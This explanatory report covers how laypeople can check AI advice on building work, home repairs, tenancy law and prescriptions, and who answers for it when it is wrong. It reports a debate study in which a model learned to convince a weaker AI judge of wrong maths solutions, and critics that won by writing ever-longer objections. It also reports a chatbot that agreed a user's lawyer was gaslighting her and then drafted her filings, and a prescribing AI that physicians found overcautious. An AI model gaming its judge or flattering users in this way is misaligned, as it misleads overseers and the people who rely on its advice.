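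*MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of the building tests, with 1,212 questions about figures from research papers in architecture and civil engineering. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 52% correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 51%, while a panel of architects and engineers averaged 95%. The gap was narrower in structural engineering, where GPT-5.5 scored 58% and the panel 89%.

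These figures exaggerate how far AI is behind, because the researchers threw out any question that a model could answer easily. In more than a third of the mistakes, the model read every number correctly but combined them wrongly. In one example, it left a thermal resistance (a measure of how well a material holds back heat) out of the calculation and got 60 mm instead of 80 mm. In about 8% of the mistakes, the model's analysis was right but its stated answer contradicted it. A careful layperson might catch this by reading the explanation as well as the conclusion.

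Models have trouble with pictures outside construction too. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people solved 96% of puzzles involving tasks such as counting separate regions in an image, while GPT-5.5 solved 11%. Everyday pictures are easier for them. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of 544 elementary questions, including one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Kelly and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, including on slight variations. Across the 18 models tested, visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped far less with images than with text.

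Newer models have come out since the tests on drawings, and AI agents have improved quickly at other professional work. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives agents whole freelance projects in fields including architecture, game development and data analysis. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Both figures combine all the fields, so they don't show how many architecture projects succeeded. Still, the increase is a good reason not to treat a result from early 2026 as a lasting limit.

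### Quantities and calculations

AI has done best at calculation when somebody else supplies the numbers. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, built a system of AI agents that turns a written description of a building's frame into a file for engineering software. The software then calculates the forces, so the results don't depend on a language model's arithmetic. The researchers tested the system ten times on each of 20 frames in each of three software packages. For every frame and package, at least nine of the ten files had no errors.

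Each description gave the height of every storey, the distance between columns, the type of supports, the loads, and the stiffness of the beams and columns. A homeowner has almost none of this. A standard formula shows how much it matters. If a beam rests on a support at each end and carries an even load, the greatest bending effect on it, called the bending moment, is

$$M = \frac{wL^2}{8}$$

where $w$ is the load on each metre and $L$ is the distance between the supports. Suppose the floor above puts 5 kilonewtons, about half a tonne, on each metre of a beam that spans 4 metres. The bending moment is then 10 kilonewton-metres. If there is also a brick wall upstairs that adds another 5 kilonewtons per metre, the moment doubles to 20. A chatbot can do either sum perfectly, but if the homeowner doesn't mention the upstairs wall, it will choose a beam for half the real load. (A real design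 also has to check how far the beam sags and whether the masonry under its ends can take the weight.)

Models do worse when they have to make the design choices themselves. *MineCEraft* (Lee, Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build bridges, roofs and houses in the video game Minecraft, with instructions that left much of the design open. On a measure of structural stability, people scored 94%, compared with 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for GPT-5 mini and 43% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, was asked to support a flat roof on five columns as stably as possible. It put two of them side by side, and the peak stress was more than twice that of an even arrangement. This is weak evidence about real projects, because stacking blocks in a game is very different from building a house.

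An AI model can also get the arithmetic right and still recommend ordering the wrong amount of material. *CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025) tested five models on 164 questions, and GPT-4.1 did best, with 75% correct. One question asked how much concrete to order for a slab with a volume of 5.33 cubic yards. GPT-4.1 chose 5, the nearest whole number, but a builder would round up, because running out halfway through a slab is much worse than having some left over. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a current one might well avoid this mistake, but a layperson would have no reason to notice the error.

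Models were already strong on written engineering questions by 2025. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged more than 4.3 out of 5 across nine fields of engineering. But they deliberately left out two things that a homeowner needs to remove a wall, local code compliance and a design for which an engineer takes formal responsibility, because a benchmark can't supply the context and liability that these involve.

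### What nobody can see

Even good drawings show only what somebody meant to build. The builder may have departed from them, and a later owner may have moved a wall or cut through a joist to fit a pipe. A light partition can also end up carrying load if the floor above sags onto it. Many older houses have no drawings, so the homeowner may have only photographs to offer.

A photograph can help a model assess visible problems, such as a crack or a damp patch, but models often make mistakes when they have to infer what is out of sight. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. In 53% of them, the model misjudged something visible. In another 41%, it drew the wrong conclusion about something out of sight, such as how many objects were behind an obstacle. Faulty logic caused only 5%. The puzzles weren't about buildings, and Du and colleagues note that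 their own test contains no pictures from building sites, so it is uncertain how well models judge a photograph of a real wall.

Often no amount of skill is enough to judge a wall from a photograph, because plaster looks the same whether or not there is a gas pipe behind it. An engineer who saw only the photograph couldn't tell either, but would normally visit, and might ask the builder to open up part of the ceiling first. A chatbot can help most by saying what needs to be exposed and what each possible finding would mean. A confident answer from the photograph alone would be a guess, and an agent that ordered the beam on that basis would be risking the homeowner's money.

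### Repairs that seem to work

Most household jobs are much smaller than removing a wall, and people who use AI for them are generally pleased with the results. In Aviva's survey of 2,002 British adults, 83% of those who had used AI for repairs would use it again, 70% reported success and 7% said they had failed. Aviva doesn't give results for the remaining 23%.

The survey makes some of the work sound more dangerous than it was. Aviva says that 39% used AI for electrical work, but that figure includes installing a dishwasher. However, 11% had used AI for help with fixing a boiler. Aviva also reports that 13% spent between £250 and £499 on fixing failed attempts, but doesn't make clear whether this is 13% of all users or only of those whose repair went wrong.

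The 70% is good evidence that AI helps people finish jobs, but much weaker evidence that the jobs were safe. People judge a repair by whether the thing works again, and many safety features do nothing noticeable until something else goes wrong. An extension lead, for example, usually has two wires that carry the current and a third, the earth wire, that normally carries none. If a fault makes the metal casing of a kettle plugged into the lead live, the earth wire gives the current a safe path and causes a fuse or circuit breaker to cut the power. If somebody fits a new plug to the lead and leaves the earth wire loose, the kettle still boils as usual, and they may not discover the mistake until the kettle develops a fault and gives someone a shock.

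A badly repaired boiler can heat water while leaking carbon monoxide, which has no smell. WorkSafe Queensland's *Licensed electrical contractors* warns that amateur electrical work might not be obviously dangerous but can kill other people who later come into contact with the installation. A survey taken soon after the work would count these jobs as successes. To find out how many were safe, researchers would have to send electricians and gas engineers to inspect them.

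### Advice that was illegal in Queensland

A customer in Queensland, Australia, asked the chatbot of Bunnings, a chain of hardware shops, how to replace the plug on an extension cord, according to Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025). The chatbot gave instructions in six steps. In Queensland, only a licensed electrician may do this work.

In Britain the same answer could have been acceptable. Changing a plug is an ordinary household job there, and 14% of Aviva's respondents had done it with AI's help. Inside Retail doesn't report any technical mistake in the six steps, so someone following them might have fitted the plug correctly. The customer's question, as quoted, didn't mention Queensland, and people who don't know that a job requires a licence have no reason to say where they live.

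Bunnings already had the right information on its customer forum, where a page lists replacing the plug on an extension lead among the jobs that need a licensed electrician. A member of staff who knew the rule would probably have told the customer to buy a new lead. The company told Inside Retail that it had strengthened the chatbot's safeguards so that customers asking about electrical, plumbing and other licensed work would be referred to a qualified tradesperson. It also put a notice above the chat box saying that the advice is general. The referral is the better protection, because the notice still relies on customers to know which jobs need a licence.

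This was one answer from one shop's chatbot, so it doesn't show how often chatbots make this mistake. In 2026 Bunnings began replacing the tool with Buddy, a shopping agent built on Google's Gemini. Buddy takes much of its guidance from the company's existing how-to articles and can add the materials for a project to the customer's online cart. A customer could have everything for a job in the cart within seconds of describing it, which makes it more important for the agent to check first whether the customer may legally do the work.

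## Ways to check an answer without being able to judge it

Someone who knew nothing about wiring could have searched Bunnings' customer forum and found that the chatbot's advice on the extension cord was illegal to follow in Queensland. That search is a form of verification, which means any procedure, by a person or a machine, that shows whether an answer is right. Laypeople can use several other forms, which catch different mistakes. The quickest take a few minutes, and the most expensive cost hundreds of pounds.

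### Looking up the parts

Someone who can't judge an answer as a whole can often check the claims it contains. Suppose a chatbot drafts a tenant's letter demanding the penalty for an unprotected deposit. The letter depends on when the tenant paid, whether any deposit protection scheme holds the money, how long the landlord had to protect it and how large the minimum penalty is. The tenant can find the date on a bank statement, ask the schemes about the deposit, and look up the deadline and the penalty on Shelter's website. This might take an hour. The chatbot can list the claims to check, but it may leave out an assumption it made without stating it.

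Every claim the letter depends on is worth checking, because a single wrong one can make the letter fail. If there are five such claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 77%.

An easy first check is to look up the legal rules an answer cites. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. In a subset of 350, about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong rule or didn't exist. A search exposes an invented rule immediately. Spotting a real but irrelevant rule takes slightly longer because someone has to open it, though sometimes the heading is enough. If the homeowner with the metal fence had opened section 106, they would have seen that it was irrelevant to the dispute.

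Looking things up does much less to expose bad reasoning or a missing argument. No5, an English barristers' chambers, points out that an answer can cite only real cases and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

### Asking a second AI

If a chatbot leaves out the deposit penalty, a second one might mention it, and asking takes a few minutes and is usually free. The less often the two make the same mistakes, the more strongly their agreement suggests that the answer is right.

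Suppose two systems each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and both are right on 81%. They agree on 82%, and when they agree they are wrong about 1.2% of the time (1 in 82). If their errors tend to coincide, agreement means less. The usual measure of this is the correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if one system's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always err together. The share of questions that both get wrong is

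$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the error rate of each. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5% of questions and both are right on 85.5%, so when they agree they are wrong about 6% of the time.

| Correlation of errors | How often they agree | How often they are wrong when they agree | First system's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 3.3% | 72% |
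| 0.5 | 91% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 0.77 | 96% | 8.3% | 21% |

These two systems are equally accurate, so when they disagree, each is as likely as the other to be wrong. A tenant whose chatbots disagree should therefore look the point up rather than switch to the second answer.

Real models' errors overlap a great deal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable in forecasting, because nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Forecasts are also probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, so the last row of the table only illustrates what such a high correlation would mean.

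*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In another, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. If that trend has continued, today's best chatbots are worse at catching one another's errors than the older models in the study. In the Colombian results, too, models that got a question wrong often agreed, choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

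The table leaves out the figures from these two studies because they measure how often models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, not how often they go wrong on the same question. The figures matter most for questions with more than two possible answers. Two systems that are both wrong about whether a wall is load-bearing must agree, but if they are both wrong about the size of the beam, they might name different sizes, which would alert the homeowner.

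A tenant who picks a chatbot at random would probably do better to ask several and take the majority answer. In a study by Manrique and colleagues, 15 models averaged about 75% on multiple-choice questions, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% and beat 11 of them. The study concludes that polling several models doesn't help, because the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% on its own, but that is only true for a user who already knows which model is best.

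### Having two AIs argue

When two chatbots disagree, a layperson could also have them debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides who won. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Experiments on debate in 2024 gave conflicting results, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit in the first study may therefore have come from debaters finding the right passage rather than from judges getting better at telling who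 was right.

Later experiments with people have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 with 70.1% accuracy after a debate, which was better than after talking to a single AI adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people who were not experts in the topics debated, which were little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Participants in the debate group chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who heard from a single AI adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change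 small enough to be due to chance.

This result supports debate less than it seems to, because guessing would have scored 50%. The comparison with a single adviser was also unfair, because the researchers told the adviser which statement to defend, and half the time that statement was false. An ordinary chatbot isn't trying to defend a falsehood. Five commercial AI models also served as judges. When they hadn't been given a false belief to start from, they picked the true statement 85% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. The participants would have done much better by asking one of those models than by judging the argument themselves.

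People were right more often when they were sure of their verdict. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges were that confident. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Talking it over after the debate did not improve accuracy.

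When the judges are AIs, debate sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on programming and logic problems, but they tested only five combinations of models, too few to establish a rule. One AI proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three combinations, where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

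Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. A layperson can therefore get much of the benefit by pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking for the strongest objection. The objection also needs checking. For example, if the objection is that there may be a wall directly above the one a homeowner wants to remove, the homeowner can go upstairs and check.

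Debate can also reward length. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker AI judge with its solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong solutions. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer. But in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, until the researchers limited their length. The limits that worked best were at most 150 words. Steyvers and colleagues found that length also increases people's confidence, so anyone who stages a debate should give both sides the same short limit.

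### Applying rules that experts have written

An adviser that works through fixed rules can't invent a law or flatter the client. In February, LawFairy (2026) announced that the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales had authorised it as a law firm that delivers its service through software. Its lawyers write and validate the legal rules, which the software then applies. The same facts always produce the same result, and the software records every step. Generative AI runs the client-facing part of the service but doesn't decide the outcome.

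LawFairy's service covers more than 70 routes to a UK visa or nationality, and an assessment costs £149. *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (Rose, 2026) describes the first consumer to complete a case, a Swiss national whose immigration adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. LawFairy identified the right category and put him in touch with a solicitor the same day. She found further unresolved issues and took the corrected application through to approval in September.

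A single success that the company chose to publicise is weak evidence of the service's accuracy, but it does show how fixed rules and an expert can complement each other. The software caught a human adviser's mistake, and the solicitor then dealt with the remaining problems.

Fixed rules suit matters that depend on defined criteria, thresholds or time limits. LawFairy passes cases that need interpretation, negotiation or strategy to an outside law firm. LawFairy doesn't handle deposits, but the same method could show the tenant whether the landlord had missed the 30-day deadline, because that only requires comparing dates. It couldn't determine whether a stain counts as damage, whether a court would award one or three times the deposit, or whether to accept an offer of half. It could also show the homeowner which approvals to get for a listed house, but not what the wall is holding up.

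The answer can also be wrong because the facts entered are wrong. If the tenant gives the date they moved in when the rule depends on the date they paid, the software will apply the rule correctly and still give a wrong answer. A mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule applies to, and a language model's mistakes can spread as widely. But an expert can read the rule, find the mistake and be sure that correcting it has fixed every future case of that kind, which nobody can yet do with a language model.

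### Auditing a sample

Nobody needs to understand how a system produces its answers to measure how often they are wrong. An expert can mark a random sample. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If 1% of an agent's answers are wrong, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers contain no errors is about 4.9%. So if experts find no errors in such a sample, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, a sample of $n$ answers with no errors puts the rate below roughly $3/n$. People who judge a chatbot by ten answers that were all right can rule out only error rates above about 26%, and even that assumes they chose the answers at random, which few people do.

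The result applies only to the kind of question in the sample. An audit of answers on deposits would show little about evictions, and it would have to be repeated when the developer changed the model. If a housing lawyer took 20 minutes to check each answer, 300 answers would take 100 hours. That is far more of a lawyer's time than one tenant could pay for, but a regulator or a large charity could afford it, and everybody who asks that kind of question could use the result.

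Utah is trying out prescriptions written by AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions there without a doctor writing them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Patients photograph their face and enter their medical history. The app scores the acne, picks from eight medicines that go on the skin, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The service costs about $5 a month, not counting the medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. For one year, the state has waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber.

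Oversight loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians review every prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, they review prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. From then on, they check at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. To move to the next stage, the app must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and not miss any "hard stop", a case where the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and a physician should take over immediately.

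This is a good design. The review is strictest when people know least about the app. The app handles one narrow kind of decision, so a sample of its past cases is a fair guide to the next one. The likely side effects are mild, such as redness and peeling. A physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board oversees the reviews.

But 100 patients can't establish much. If the physicians agree with 95 of the 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 89%. A clean record on hard stops is even weaker evidence, because only the patients who needed one count. If five of the first 100 did and the app caught all five, it might still miss up to 45% of such cases. If it caught all 25 among 500 patients, that upper limit would fall to about 11%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla also tested the app on more than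 10,000 cases beforehand, which is reassuring if those cases resembled real patients.

In the last stage, most patients get no individual check. Suppose the app treats 1,000 people a month and makes a harmful mistake with five of them. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of these mistakes in any month, and about a 79% chance over three months. By then the app would have harmed 15 people. Spot checks mainly protect later patients, by showing that something has gone wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from excluding liability for harm in its terms of use, which gives the company a reason to worry about the mistakes that the sample misses.

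An AI can also be wrong when a doctor agrees with it. Utah began an earlier pilot in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that after five months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI proposed and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%. When the AI passed a case to a physician, the physician thought this was overcautious 31% of the time. The physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so if it had failed to ask about a side effect, they could have caught this only by noticing that the record was incomplete.

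Following up with patients can reveal problems that a review of the records misses. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. About three months into its pilot, Doctronic had reported no serious safety incidents, but Utah did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, according to the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

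### Paying an expert to check

An expert is the best protection against omissions, because they know what a complete answer should contain. If the tenant's letter dealt only with the cleaning bill, a housing solicitor reading it would probably ask about deposit protection within minutes. Having an expert check an answer can also cost much less than having them do the whole job. One example is the newspaper column's suggestion to pay a professional for 15 minutes to look over an AI-written specification.

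How much an expert catches depends on what they see. A builder who spends 15 minutes reading a specification might notice that a beam looks too light for its span, but would not know about a brick wall above the beam if the specification leaves it out. To catch that omission, the homeowner has to pay around £400 for an engineer to visit the house.

It also helps to ask the solicitor "What would you have done in my position?" instead of "Is this letter all right?", since the second question invites them to correct the wording rather than look beyond it. The expert, like a second chatbot, should see the facts before the AI's answer. Davies warns that sending a lawyer a long AI-written analysis could increase the bill. The lawyer may have to read it and check its references.

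Experts make mistakes too, and they can disagree, as the lawyers in Drozdov and colleagues' test and the fire safety experts in Hong Kong did. One expert's approval therefore makes an answer safer without making it certain. (Whether the expert also becomes answerable for the advice depends on what they agreed to do.)

### Inspecting the work

An inspector tests the work itself, so it makes no difference whether the plan came from a chatbot, a builder or a video. Healey's *DIY jobs you shouldn't attempt yourself (and those you can)* describes the rules for British homes. Some electrical jobs, such as installing a new circuit or replacing a fuse box, need sign-off from the local authority's building control department, though a registered electrician can sign off their own work. Anyone else has to notify building control, wait for permission to start, and pay for an inspection. Only engineers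 on the Gas Safe Register should do gas work.

Self-certification is convenient, but the person who approves the work is also paid for it, the conflict of interest that Darby and Karni described in repairs. Much of the value of self-certification comes from the electrician's training and from having a registration to lose. An independent inspector has no financial stake in the work but sees it only briefly, and can't see, for example, how a beam rests on the masonry once plasterboard covers it.

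An inspection also comes late. If the inspector finds that the beam is too light, the homeowner has already paid for it and its installation. Passing shows only that the work meets the regulations, not that it was needed, so the homeowner may still have bought a steel beam to replace a wall that wasn't holding anything up.

Checking the plans first avoids some of this waste, and some American cities now use software to help. Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that Honolulu was one of the first, with a tool called CivCheck that compares applications with local codes and points out missing information. Denver accepts only about 37% of applications in the first round and hopes to reach 80% with an AI system costing about $4.6 million over five years. Louisville is still trying a similar tool with a small group of builders, and the city says early tests suggest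 it could cut avoidable resubmissions by half or more. City officials generally intend to leave the final decision to staff.

These tools address one of the chatbot's main weaknesses by telling applicants which information is missing. But they check an application against the rules, not against the house. If the drawing shows joists running parallel to the wall when they actually rest on it, the plans could pass and the ceiling could still come down. Denver's council approved the contract with one vote against, from a member who said local architects and developers doubted whether AI could handle the conditions on individual sites.

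Legal work has fewer safeguards of this kind. A judge may eventually point out what is wrong with a claim, but no official reads a tenant's letter accepting half the deposit before it goes to the landlord.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself, on average, if

$$e \times d \times L > c$$

where $e$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check reveals the error in time, $L$ is the loss this would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a chatbot is wrong about the homeowner's wall, an engineer would catch 80% of such errors, and a mistake would cost £20,000. The engineer's visit is then worth 5% × 80% × £20,000, or £800, which is twice the £400 fee. If a mistake would cost only £500, the visit is worth £20 and the homeowner should save the money. With these chances, the visit pays for itself if the loss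 would be more than £10,000.

By the same rule, even a weak check is worth making if it takes very little time or money. If a wrong answer would lose someone £500, asking a second chatbot that catches half of the first one's errors is worth £12.50, which is reasonable for a few minutes' work. For the tenant, whose minimum penalty is £1,200, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth £48, enough to justify contacting the deposit schemes but probably not paying for an hour with a solicitor.

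The rule treats a large loss as no worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Someone whom a £20,000 bill would ruin has good reason to pay more for a check than the rule allows. The rule is also a poor guide when somebody could die, as with a loose earth wire, because people can't sensibly put a price on a death.

The main difficulty is that a layperson seldom knows what numbers to use. If the chatbot were wrong 2% of the time instead of 5%, the engineer's visit would be worth £320, less than it costs. The homeowner can't find out from any published test which figure is closer for a question like theirs. Even within one test, the error rate depends on the kind of answer. In the Colombian study, Gemini 3.1 Pro got fewer than 10% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, but averaged only 0.447 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers.

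The loss is just as hard to estimate. Healey cites a 2024 survey for the insurer Direct Line in which 22% of people who did their own repairs ended up calling in a professional, at an average cost of £919. That average covers failed DIY projects in general, few of which can have involved removing a load-bearing wall. A homeowner who used it would value the engineer's visit at about £37 and skip it.

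People are likely to underestimate the value of a check when they need it most, because the same mistake can hide both the error in an answer and what they could lose by relying on it. If the chatbot wrongly treats the wall as only a partition, it will also suggest to the homeowner that little can go wrong. Likewise, a tenant who has never heard of the deposit penalty will not count it among the things they could lose.

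The homeowner can partly avoid this by asking what would happen if the answer were wrong, for example, "If this wall does hold up the floor above, what could removing it cost me?" A chatbot can answer that without knowing anything about the house. If the answer is around £20,000, the engineer is worth the £400 as long as the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. Somebody whose only evidence is that the wall sounded hollow can't be 97.5% sure that it is a partition.

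## Who is answerable when the advice is wrong

Checks catch many wrong answers, but people will still act on some wrong advice. A tenant who accepted half the deposit because of bad advice will want to know who will make up the loss. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must answer for the advice and bear consequences if it is wrong. It gives advisers a reason to be careful, provides redress, such as compensation or a correction, to the people they harm, and stops the worst advisers from advising anyone else.

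A single measure seldom deters carelessness, compensates the person harmed and protects future clients. A fine deters carelessness, but the money goes to the state. An insurer's payment compensates the person harmed, but may have little effect on the adviser. Striking off a solicitor protects future clients, but does not compensate past ones.

### What stands behind a professional's advice

Suppose a solicitor in England tells the tenant to accept half the deposit and never mentions the penalty. The tenant can complain to the firm and then, free of charge, to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order the firm to pay up to £50,000. The tenant can also sue for negligence. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires firms to carry insurance of at least £2 million per claim, or £3 million for most firms set up as companies. It also runs a compensation fund, mainly for clients whose solicitor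 has taken their money, and can bring solicitors before a tribunal that can strike them off.

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a seal and signature on structural drawings. The seal identifies the engineer responsible for the design, and the state's licensing board can revoke the licence of an engineer who seals careless work. England has no such seal, and anybody can use the title "structural engineer". A homeowner there who wants similar protection has to look for a chartered engineer and ask for proof of insurance.

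| What accountability should do | Solicitor in England | Engineer who seals drawings in the US | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter carelessness | Complaints, lawsuits, fines | Lawsuits, discipline by the state board | The developer's reputation, and some risk of lawsuits and action by regulators |
| Compensate the person harmed | Ombudsman, compulsory insurance, compensation fund | A negligence claim, often but not always with insurance behind it | Little: the terms of use limit most claims |
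| Remove bad advisers | A tribunal can strike the solicitor off | The board can revoke the licence | There is no licence to revoke, but the developer can correct or withdraw the model |

Even when the advice comes from a solicitor, the tenant has to notice the mistake before claiming, and may never notice it because they can't judge the advice themselves. Regulators can act without a complaint from the client, because judges and other lawyers also report misconduct, but regulators may act too late. In February 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) intervened in PM Law Group, taking control of its files and client money. After an independent review of how the SRA had handled the events before the intervention, the SRA's chief executive said the regulator needed to become less reactive.

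### What a chatbot user has agreed to

People who use ChatGPT agree not to rely on it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI's American terms have also capped what the company owes a user at the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months, too little to cover a lost deposit.

In English law, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 limits such terms. A business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and other terms bind consumers only if they are fair. A business must also use reasonable care and skill in any service that a consumer pays for. It is unclear what reasonable care requires of a company whose chatbot gives the right answer 98 times out of 100, or whether someone on a free plan could rely on this rule.

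On 29 October 2025, OpenAI changed its usage policies to prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, "such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). Mark McCreary, a lawyer interviewed in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026), thinks this will probably protect OpenAI against claims over advice given after the change.

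The new wording restricted what users may do with ChatGPT. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said a few days later that the model's behaviour had not changed. When Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro about a resignation in July 2026, it still gave an opinion on the person's position. The tenant who asks whether to accept half the deposit will therefore probably get an answer, but under terms that make the tenant bear the risk of following it.

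### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois over legal help that ChatGPT had given to the insurer's opponent. Most of the facts come from Nippon Life's complaint (2026), so they are one side's account.

Graciela Dela Torre worked for a logistics company whose staff had disability cover with Nippon. In 2019 the insurer accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, but it stopped paying in November 2021. She sued through lawyers and settled in January 2024, giving up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed the case "with prejudice", which meant she could not bring it again.

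A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors and missing documents. He replied that there were no errors and that the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that they had pressed her to sign a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025 because second thoughts about a settlement are not a valid reason to reopen a lawsuit.

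In March 2025, Dela Torre added Nippon to a second lawsuit, which she had just started against two other companies. Nippon says she used ChatGPT to draft 30 further filings in the first case and more than 50 in the second, and it puts its costs at about $300,000.

One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 federal decision about arbitration in an employee benefits dispute. Nippon calls this a hallucination. But Bayles points out that the Supreme Court of Illinois decided a case of that name in 2011 and refused to let Gateway, a computer company, force a customer into arbitration. That case was about consumer protection, so it didn't support Dela Torre's argument in the way she claimed. A layperson who searched for the name alone would have found a real case and might have stopped there, so the court and year are worth checking too.

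Nippon makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally led Dela Torre to break it. It argues that ChatGPT knew because she had described the settlement to it, and that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged.
- **Abuse of process.** This means using court procedures for a purpose they were not made for. Nippon says Dela Torre wanted revenge and that OpenAI helped her.
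- **Practising law without a licence.** Nippon argues that ChatGPT did legal research, gave advice and drafted court documents, all without a licence.

The plaintiff is asking for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages, and court orders barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois and from giving Dela Torre further legal help.

OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that the company argued that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or skill to apply. OpenAI added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her own cases was the one to decide whether her arguments were appropriate.

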